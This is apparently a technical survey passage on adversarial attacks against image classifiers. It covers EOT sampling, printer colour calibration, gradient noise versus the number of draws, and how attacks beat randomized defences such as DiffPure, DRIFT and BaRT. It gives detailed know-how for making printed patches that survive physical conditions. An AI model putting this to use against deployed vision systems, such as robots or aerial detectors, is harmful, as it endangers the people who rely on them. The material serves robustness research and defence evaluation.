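*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) later used an iPhone 16, a stereo camera and a dashboard camera to measure pixels instead of attack success. It found clear colour differences between digital patches and printed stickers, and found that most pixels in a physical scene change from one frame to the next. In one comparison, about 72% of pixels differed, by as many as 96 brightness levels. These measurements don't establish the paper's conclusion that an attack must optimize its patches in the physical world to ensure success. A pixel counts as changed even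 if it moves by one level, and random noise in the simulation may be enough to cover such changes.

### Sampling the colour error or measuring it

An attacker who knows that the printed colours will be wrong can sample many possible errors or measure the actual one. Athalye and colleagues sampled errors for their printed objects, drawing a separate factor (0.7 to 1.3) and offset (±0.15) for each colour channel. If the factor is applied before the offset, a channel value of 0.5 can become anything from 0.20 to 0.80, so a neutral grey can become strong red in one draw and strong blue in another.

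These ranges cover large errors without a model of the printer, which suited a printer whose colours varied between prints. But a separate factor for each channel can't represent an ink that absorbs light in two channels at once, or a printer that dulls only vivid colours. Athalye and colleagues suspected, but didn't test, that a finer colour model would have allowed a smaller perturbation.

Sharif and colleagues used a measured colour map for their eyeglass frames. Huang and colleagues use a learned one in TRAP, their later attack on a robot arm. They print a board of reference colours, photograph it under real conditions and train a small neural network to predict the photographed colour from the colour in the file. The network has two hidden layers of 16 units and 387 parameters in total. During optimization, it converts the patch's colours before the homography step.

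The network receives all three channels together, so it can learn how the inks affect one another and the shape of the tone curve. It models the printer, paper, light and camera as one combined effect, so the attacker doesn't need a separate model of each. But the mapping holds only for that combination, and it can't learn blur, glare or sharpening because it converts each pixel separately.

Huang and colleagues show pictures in which the calibrated simulation looks much closer to the photograph than the uncalibrated one. They don't report success rates with and without calibration, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They also report that the tablecloth version kept working under different lighting, but they support this only with pictures, not success rates.

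Sampling a narrower range of conditions allows a weaker pattern, but that pattern may fail when real conditions fall outside the range. Suppose the attack works only if two neighbouring areas of the pattern differ by at least 0.10 in one channel when the image reaches the model. If printing and photographing may multiply the difference by anything from 0.7 to 1.3, the file needs a difference of 0.143 to guarantee 0.10 in every case. If measurements show that the factor stays between 0.9 and 1.0, a difference of 0.111 is enough, about 22% less. But if the next print has a factor of 0.75, the first pattern still gives a difference of 0.107, while the second gives only 0.083, which is too small. Because EOT optimizes an average, the real reduction may be smaller than 22%.

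Measuring suits an attacker who can print and photograph a test board where the pattern will be used, with the same printer, a fixed camera and steady light. TRAP's threat model assumes this kind of access. Wide sampling is safer when colours vary between prints, the light changes or the camera is unknown, because a precise measurement of one combination of print, light and camera can be wrong for another. For unknown cameras, Wei and colleagues' results suggest that searching for the worst settings can work better than random sampling. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes another option from earlier work, which is to build image harmonization (matching the colours of an inserted object to the picture around it) into patch generation.

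An attacker can also combine measurement and sampling, as Huang and colleagues do, by measuring and correcting the average colour error and sampling the remaining variation. The sampled range should match how much the colours vary, which the attacker can estimate by printing the board several times and photographing the prints at different hours. Huang and colleagues describe only a single print and photograph, which give no estimate of that variation.

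## How many transformations to sample, and the noise in the gradient

Adding angles, lamp colours or camera errors to the sampling distribution gives the attack more to average over, but each optimization step can average over only a few draws. The gradient is therefore an estimate with a random error. If the error is large, the pattern may end up far from the best one that the transformation ranges allow, and an attacker can't tell from the success rate alone whether the ranges or the noise caused the shortfall.

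### The estimate and its error

Let $g$ be the true gradient, averaged over the whole sampling distribution, and let $g_i$ be the gradient from a single draw. With $n$ independent draws, the attack follows the estimate

$$\hat g_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

The gradient variance measures how far a single draw's gradient typically lies from the true one:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g_i - g\rVert^2, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g_n - g\rVert^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

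The second equation holds because the errors of independent draws are uncorrelated, so the cross terms in their squared sum average to zero, leaving $n$ terms of size $\sigma^2/n^2$. Taking four times as many draws therefore halves the typical error.

An attack mainly needs the right direction, so the error matters relative to the length of $g$. A picture has hundreds of thousands of pixel values, and in that many dimensions a random error is usually almost perpendicular to $g$. The true gradient and the error then form the two short sides of a right triangle, which gives

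$$\cos(\hat g_n, g) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma^2/(n\lVert g\rVert^2)}}$$

Suppose the variance of one draw is nine times the squared length of the true gradient. The cosine between the estimated and true gradients is then about 0.32 for one draw, 0.73 for ten and 0.90 for forty. For a small step of fixed length, this cosine is also the fraction of the best possible improvement that the step achieves, which is about a third with one draw.

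In the linear model, every view's gradient has length 1 and every pair has cosine $\rho$. When the range contains many views, the squared length of the true gradient is $\rho$ and the variance is $1-\rho$. A ratio of variance to squared length of nine therefore corresponds to $\rho = 0.1$. The table gives the cosine for three values of $\rho$.

| Draws per step | $\rho = 0.2$ (ratio 4) | $\rho = 0.1$ (ratio 9) | $\rho = 0.02$ (ratio 49) |
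|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 |

Noise and conflict between views each reduce the attack's gain. With $\rho = 0.1$, even a noise-free gradient gains only $0.32\epsilon$ per view on average, because the best change differs from view to view. More draws bring the attack closer to this limit but can't raise it. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* addresses the conflict by changing how the attack combines gradients from different viewpoints.

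### Why wider ranges usually add noise

A wider range of transformations adds views whose gradients are less alike. The sampled gradients then vary more, and the average gradient has a smaller norm because they partly cancel. Both effects lower the cosine for a given number of samples.

Widening the range of transformations can reduce the variance of the gradient and still make the estimate worse. Suppose the variance is nine times the squared length of the true gradient, and the attack then spends half its draws on views so distant that the pattern has no effect on the model and the gradient is zero. The variance drops from 9 to 4.75 (in units of the original squared gradient length), but the squared length of the true gradient drops from 1 to 0.25, so the ratio rises to 19. With ten draws, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients falls from 0.73 to 0.59.

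The ratio also changes during the optimization. In the form of EOT with a visibility penalty, the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the pattern approaches the best one, but the gradients from different views still differ, so the estimated direction is noisiest at the end.

Averaging the log-probability, as EOT does, adds to this effect. The gradient of $\log P(y_t)$ with respect to the target label's score is $1 - P(y_t)$, so a view where the model already gives the target 99% contributes almost nothing. If a pattern succeeds confidently in 90% of views, a batch of ten contains one failing view on average, and that view supplies most of the gradient. About 35% of batches contain no failing view.

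### More draws or more steps

An attacker who can afford 2,000 gradient computations could take 200 steps with ten draws each or 2,000 steps with one. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, apply a standard result on noisy optimization to this problem. After $T$ steps, the distance from the best achievable objective is of the order

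$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{T}}\right)$$

The result holds if the objective is smooth (its gradient never changes abruptly) and convex (it has no false optima), the variance never exceeds $\sigma^2$, and the step size is suitable. Objectives involving neural networks are generally not convex, so the formula is only a guide.

With $n$ draws per step, $\sigma$ becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the total number of gradients is $B = nT$, the bound becomes

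$$O\!\left(\frac{n}{B} + \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B}}\right)$$

The noise term depends only on the total number of draws, not on how the attacker divides them among steps. For a fixed total, the other term grows with $n$, so the bound is lower with many steps and few draws per step. But a graphics processor can run ten draws in parallel, which may take much less time than ten successive steps.

Many attacks use only the sign of each pixel's gradient, a case the bound doesn't cover. If a pixel's sampled gradient is normally distributed with a standard deviation three times its mean, one draw gives the right sign 63% of the time, and the average of nine draws gives it 84% of the time. If the attack instead takes nine signed steps with one draw each, the pixel ends up on the right side of its starting point 79% of the time, assuming the true gradient barely changes between steps. Averaging before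 taking the sign therefore keeps slightly more information.

Momentum lets an attack average over steps without computing extra gradients. It moves the pattern along a running sum of past gradients in which each gradient counts $\mu$ times as much as the one after it. If the true gradient stays the same and the draws are independent, the variance of this weighted average is $(1-\mu)/(1+\mu)$ times that of a single step's gradient. For $\mu = 0.9$ the factor is 1/19, so ten draws per step with momentum are about as accurate as 190 without it. The gain is smaller in practice because the older gradients were computed on earlier versions of the pattern.

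### Reusing poses and fixing the set

Published attacks on physical objects sample quite different numbers of transformations. Ji and colleagues averaged four per step for their sign-edge patches, Athalye's tutorial uses ten, and Lennon and colleagues used batches of 32 images. At a variance ratio of nine, those counts would give cosines of 0.55, 0.73 and 0.88, although the ratio surely differs between attacks.

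For their rendered objects, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of 40 poses. Rendering a new pose took a lot of computation, so they reused up to 80% of the batch at each step, which left at least eight new poses to render. At that minimum, a 200-step run renders 1,632 poses instead of 8,000. Reuse reduces only the rendering, because the attack still runs the network on all 40 images at each step.

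Reusing poses keeps each step smooth, but the noise averages out less over time. Each pose stays in the batch for five steps on average, so its error recurs in several consecutive updates. If the true gradient changes slowly, the error accumulated over the run is about as large as with eight fresh poses per step. Reuse also lets the pattern adapt briefly to the poses in the batch, which is harmless as long as new poses keep replacing them.

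If the attack never replaces its sampled transformations, the pattern can fit them and fail on others, as the cat image optimized at five zoom levels did. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found the same problem in Xie and colleagues' test of their own defence. The defence randomly enlarges each image to between 299 and 330 pixels across, then pads it at a random position to 331 pixels, which allows 12,528 combinations. Xie and colleagues attacked it using a small fixed set of combinations and reported that the classifier still labelled 32.8% of images correctly. They dismissed an attack over more combinations as computationally impossible.

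Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead drew new combinations at each step and reduced accuracy to 0%. Their attack produced the chosen label for every image in ten out of ten runs. It did not need to cover all 12,528 combinations, because the fresh draws kept it from adapting to only a few of them.

### How the number of draws changes the result

Most experiments on how many transformations to sample are attacks on randomized defences, which randomly alter the input or the network before each prediction. As in a physical attack, one image has to work on average over random changes, but here the defender's software makes the changes, and the attacker can reproduce them exactly.

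Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that ten draws per step gave useful gradients against a network that randomly switches off some of its internal values. Their attack could change each pixel by at most 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it reduced the network's accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set to 0%. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, also chose ten after a pilot test found no significant gain from more draws.

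In their main tests, averaging over ten draws per step did only marginally better than using one, perhaps because the one-draw attacks already averaged over many draws across their 100 steps. This fits the theory, in which the noise term depends on the total number of draws.

A plateau at ten can also mean that something else limits the attack. Wang, Wang and colleagues' own defence switches randomly among parallel, separately trained parts of a network. With up to 30 choices at each of two points, it contains up to 900 networks, and their gradients may conflict so much that no single image fools most of them. The defences in the study with a larger spread of gradients resisted the ordinary attack better. The defence rate was 29% for the unprotected network, 40% with random noise inside the network and 70% with the 900 switched networks.

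*DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) reports a different result. Its defence passes each image through one of several small filters, chosen at random. Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters so that gradients through different filters point in different directions, and measured agreement by the squared cosine between them. The squared cosine doesn't distinguish gradients that agree from gradients that oppose each other, and this distinction matters a lot to an attacker who averages them.

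The attacks on a vision transformer used 5, 10 and 20 sampled transformations per step, with all other settings the same. The table shows the share of images the model still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Budget per pixel | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws | Gain from 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 1.06 points |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 3.71 points |
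| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 5.82 points |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 6.34 points |

Ten draws were nearly enough at the smallest budget but clearly too few at the larger ones. In the linear model, the gain is proportional to the budget times the cosine, so the same improvement in the cosine moves the model's scores eight times as far at 8/255 as at 1/255. This probably explains why extra draws helped more at larger budgets.

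The main tests of the defence against attackers who know about it used only five draws per step. At 4/255, this model kept 56.7% accuracy in those tests, close to the table's 57.6% for five draws, but only 38.6% with 20 draws. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so the defence may be weaker still.

The experiment also doesn't separate the number of draws from total computation, which quadruples from the first column to the third. A fair comparison would have given the five-draw attack four times as many steps. An attacker might also avoid sampling. With four filters, as in the main tests, averaging one gradient per filter gives the exact expected gradient if the filters are equally likely. Five random draws include all four filters only 23% of the time.

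Computation time can limit how many draws an evaluator uses. DiffPure, a defence based on diffusion purification, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, in the hope of removing the adversarial perturbation too. Guesmi and Shafique measured 17 seconds per image at DiffPure's strongest setting. An attack with 40 steps and five draws per step needs 200 forward passes through the defence, which take 57 minutes for one image, not counting backward passes. With 20 draws per step, the forward passes take 3.8 hours.

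They reported that DiffPure kept 36.4% accuracy on one classifier under a simple iterative EOT attack and 40.9% under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. They did not have enough memory to compute full gradients through the diffusion model. With so few draws and no exact gradient, the attack could have fallen short of its best result, leaving accuracy higher than a stronger attack would.

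### An attack that reduced the noise

Sitawarin and colleagues give the most detailed evidence on gradient noise. They tested a defence that draws 14 transformations at random from 18 types, such as rotation, blur, noise and JPEG compression, and applies them to each image in random order. The defence repeats this 20 times, classifies each result and averages the predicted probabilities. They tuned the strengths of the transformations to make the defence as hard to attack as possible.

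The main tests used 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-label subset of ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255 and ten draws per attack step. The defended classifier was right on 89.0% of unaltered images. A standard EOT attack reduced this to 70.8%, and the paper's own attack reduced it to 6.3%. The gap was far narrower on CIFAR-10, which has much smaller images. Accuracy there was 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the paper's attack.

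Their attack changes three things:

- **The loss.** Standard EOT computes a loss for each draw and averages the losses. The new attack averages the model's raw scores (logits) over the draws and then maximizes the highest wrong label's average score minus the correct label's.
- **The backward pass.** ResNet classifiers contain blocks of layers and "skip connections" that carry signals around them. The skip gradient method halves the gradient that passes through the blocks, so the gradient through the connections counts for more.
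- **The optimizer.** The attack keeps six momentum terms with different values of $\mu$ and averages them, so its success depends less on choosing one good value.

Among the losses and backward passes compared, standard EOT had the highest gradient variance and was the weakest attack, while the new loss with the skip gradient method had a low variance and was the strongest. This fits the theory but doesn't prove that lower variance caused the improvement, because each change also alters which gradient the attack estimates.

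The table shows accuracy under attack without the new optimizer. The first three columns of results use ten draws and vary the number of steps. The last three use 200 steps and vary the number of draws.

| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82.3% | 73.4% | 71.7% | 74.8% | 74.5% | 76.1% |
| New loss | 80.7% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 70.7% | 66.6% | 62.5% |
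| New loss and skip gradient | 80.1% | 63.8% | 51.7% | 66.9% | 62.6% | 59.6% |

Increasing the number of draws from 5 to 20 did not improve standard EOT. Two columns report the same setting, 200 steps with ten draws, and their results differ by up to 1.2 points, so the small rise at 20 draws may be due to chance. A better attack later reduced the defence's accuracy to 6.3%, but an evaluator who saw only this row might have concluded that five draws were enough and that the defence kept about 75% accuracy. The plateau that Wang, Wang and colleagues found at ten draws could likewise mean either that ten draws are enough or that the attack is too weak.

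The other two rows improve with more steps and with more draws. No two settings use the same total number of gradients, but rough interpolation between the step counts suggests that extra steps helped at least as much as extra draws. For example, the third attack reached 59.6% with 200 steps of 20 draws, while interpolation gives about 58% for 400 steps of 10 draws.

Momentum had the largest effect. With standard EOT's loss and the new optimizer, accuracy fell to 23%, though slowly. With the new loss and the skip gradient method but no momentum, it fell to 51%. With all three, it fell to about 6%. Even this attack needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, which was too many to run during training, so Sitawarin and colleagues used only 50 steps when they tried to train a classifier against it. On Imagenette, the training raised accuracy under attack only from 6.3% to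 8.7%.

### Sharing one order within a step

The defence applies its transformations in a random order, so each of the ten draws in a step normally has a different order. Sitawarin and colleagues found that EOT worked much better if all ten draws used the same transformations in the same order, while their strengths still varied. This change alone reduced the defence's accuracy from 70.8% to 51.4%, and the variance fell from 0.97 to 0.94.

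The shared-order gradient is described as biased but less noisy. Its variance is only slightly lower, at about 0.94 instead of 0.97, but these figures are for signed gradients, whose entries are all +1 or −1. For such entries, the variance and the squared average add up to 1, so the squared average doubled from about 0.03 to 0.06, meaning that draws within one step agreed considerably more.

However, part of that agreement applies only to the order in the current step, and the next step uses another. Ten draws in ten different orders have an expected squared error of about 0.97/10, or 0.097, relative to the average over all orders. Ten draws in one shared order have an error of 0.94/10 plus the 0.03 by which orders differ, or about 0.124. On this calculation the shared order gives a slightly worse estimate of the true gradient, so variance alone can't explain why the attack improved so much.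 Using one order within each step may let the attack make progress that conflicting signs would otherwise cancel, but the paper doesn't test this.

The shared order also makes it harder to tell how much the other changes helped, because every attack in the paper except standard EOT used it. Without momentum, the new loss and skip gradient method reached 51%, almost exactly what the shared order achieved alone. The paper doesn't give the number of steps in the shared-order test, so the new loss and skip gradient method may have added little without momentum, or they may have reached 51% in fewer steps.

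### Errors that averaging can't remove

Sampling more transformations reduces random error in the gradient but leaves systematic error unchanged. Sitawarin and colleagues demonstrate this with BaRT, an earlier defence that applies a random selection of transformations, some without usable derivatives. The original evaluation of BaRT trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and backpropagated through them.

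On a version of BaRT with only differentiable transformations, an EOT attack with exact gradients reduced accuracy to 26.1%. With the imitation networks in the backward pass, accuracy was 65.3%. Ignoring the transformations in the backward pass reduced accuracy further, to 41.3%. Each output pixel of an imitation network depended only on input pixels fewer than 11 pixels away, so the network couldn't represent a crop that moves pixels across a 224-by-224 image.

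An attacker who simulates JPEG compression, colour rounding or a camera's processing faces the same problem. If the backward pass through such a step is wrong, all the draws can share the error, and a larger batch then reduces the noise in the gradient estimate without correcting its direction.

### What carries over to printed patterns

The attacker knows the distribution that a randomized defence uses, so a more accurate estimate of the average gradient directly improves the attack. For a printed pattern, a more accurate estimate only improves the fit to the attacker's simulation.

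The defence that Sitawarin and colleagues attacked also averages its 20 predictions before choosing a label, while a vision system may classify each camera frame separately. This difference affects the new loss most. Suppose there are only two labels and the margin is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's, so the model errs when the margin is positive. The table compares two patterns over four equally likely views.

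| Pattern | Margins in the four views | Average margin | Average log-probability of the wrong label | Frames misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20, −2, −2, −2 | +3.5 | −1.60 | 1 of 4 |
| B | +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1.0 | −0.31 | 4 of 4 |

Pattern A has the higher average margin, although it fools the model in only one frame out of four. Pattern B fools it in all four and scores higher under standard EOT. The margin loss is less noisy partly because it gives every view equal weight, but this also means it keeps rewarding larger margins in views where the attack has already succeeded. Pattern A wouldn't even fool a defence that averages probabilities, since the wrong label's average probability is only 34%. The margin loss would better match a vision system that adds up raw scores over several frames before deciding.

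Momentum doesn't depend on how the system combines its predictions, so its benefit is more likely to carry over. The shared order matters less, because physical attacks usually apply their transformations in one fixed order. A comparable choice would be to use the same background for all of a step's draws, but Sitawarin and colleagues didn't test that.

Their AutoAttack results also suggest that stopping too early can weaken an attack. AutoAttack with ten-draw EOT left 85.5% accuracy and was weaker than standard EOT. They attribute this partly to AutoAttack usually ending each attack as soon as the model makes one mistake. With random transformations, one mistake may come from a lucky draw, so an attacker should keep optimizing until the pattern succeeds across many fresh draws.

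None of these experiments tested printed attacks, and all of them limited the attack to small changes across all pixels. AdvScene varied the number of views per step for patches, but it changed the transformation ranges at the same time. The best number of draws for an unrestricted patch is therefore still uncertain.

### Replacing the draws with a convolution

For flat pictures, an attacker can also avoid sampling. Xiang, Su and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Adversarial Attacks Using an Affine-Invariant Gradient Estimator*, compute one gradient on the untransformed picture and average shifted, rotated and rescaled copies of it. EOT computes a gradient at each transformed picture, moves it back into the original position and then averages. If $F$ is the transformation and $\nabla J$ the gradient of the loss, the approximation is

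$$\mathbb{E}\big[F^{-1}(\nabla J(F(x)))\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[F^{-1}(\nabla J(x))\big]$$

The right-hand side needs only one pass through the network. Averaging shifted copies of the gradient is a convolution, which replaces each value with an average of its neighbours, weighted by the probabilities of the shifts. To include rotation and scaling, the method converts the gradient to polar coordinates, which describe each point by its angle and distance from the centre. A rotation then becomes a shift in angle, so a second convolution can average over rotations.

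Scaling is only approximately a constant shift in distance from the centre. Enlarging a picture by 10% moves a point 50 pixels from the centre outward by 5 pixels and a point 100 pixels away by 10, while a convolution moves both by the same amount. Xiang and colleagues accept this error for small changes of scale.

They also bound the error in the gradient by $c_1 c_2$, where $c_1$ limits how fast the gradient changes as the image changes, and $c_2$ is the average distance between the transformed image and the original. Wider transformation ranges increase $c_2$, so the method replaces random error with a systematic error that grows with the range. Taking more steps doesn't reduce this systematic error.

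The tests attacked Inception v3 with a budget of 16/255 and counted any wrong label as a success. EOT used 50 draws and 50 steps, and the other attacks used 10 steps. DIM, an existing attack, randomly resizes and pads the picture in 70% of steps and uses momentum, so it resembles EOT with one draw per step. The rows for scale also include a 30° rotation and a shift of 20 pixels in each direction.

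| Test | EOT | Iterative attack | Iterative with convolution | DIM | DIM with convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
| Rotated by −30° | 82.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Scale 0.5 | 52.6% | 38.7% | 82.0% | 70.7% | 90.0% |
| Scale 1.0 | 82.4% | 58.4% | 85.1% | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Scale 1.5 | 81.9% | 41.7% | 61.5% | 85.5% | 85.5% |

The convolution raised the simple iterative attack's success at every transformed setting, but EOT still did much better at scale 1.5. Adding the convolution to DIM helped at scale 0.5 but made little difference at the other settings. DIM's random resizing and momentum therefore explain much of the combined method's lead over EOT.

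Xiang and colleagues report that the combined method took 566 seconds for 1,000 pictures, while EOT took 56,580. The combined method also had a higher average success rate, 94.0% compared with 77.9%. But EOT fooled the model on only 82% of unchanged pictures, while simple attacks fooled it on all of them, so the EOT version may have been poorly optimized. It used 2,500 gradients per picture, so its step size or optimizer is a more likely cause than noise.

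In a test with printed pictures under three physical settings, Inception v3 still recognized 18 to 24% of the photographs after EOT, 12 to 15% after DIM and 6 to 11% after DIM with the convolution. Another reason the convolution may have helped in print is that it blurs the gradient, which makes the perturbation smoother and so more likely to survive being photographed.

The method handles only shifts, in-plane rotations and scaling, so it can't replace sampling for a 3D object such as the turtle.
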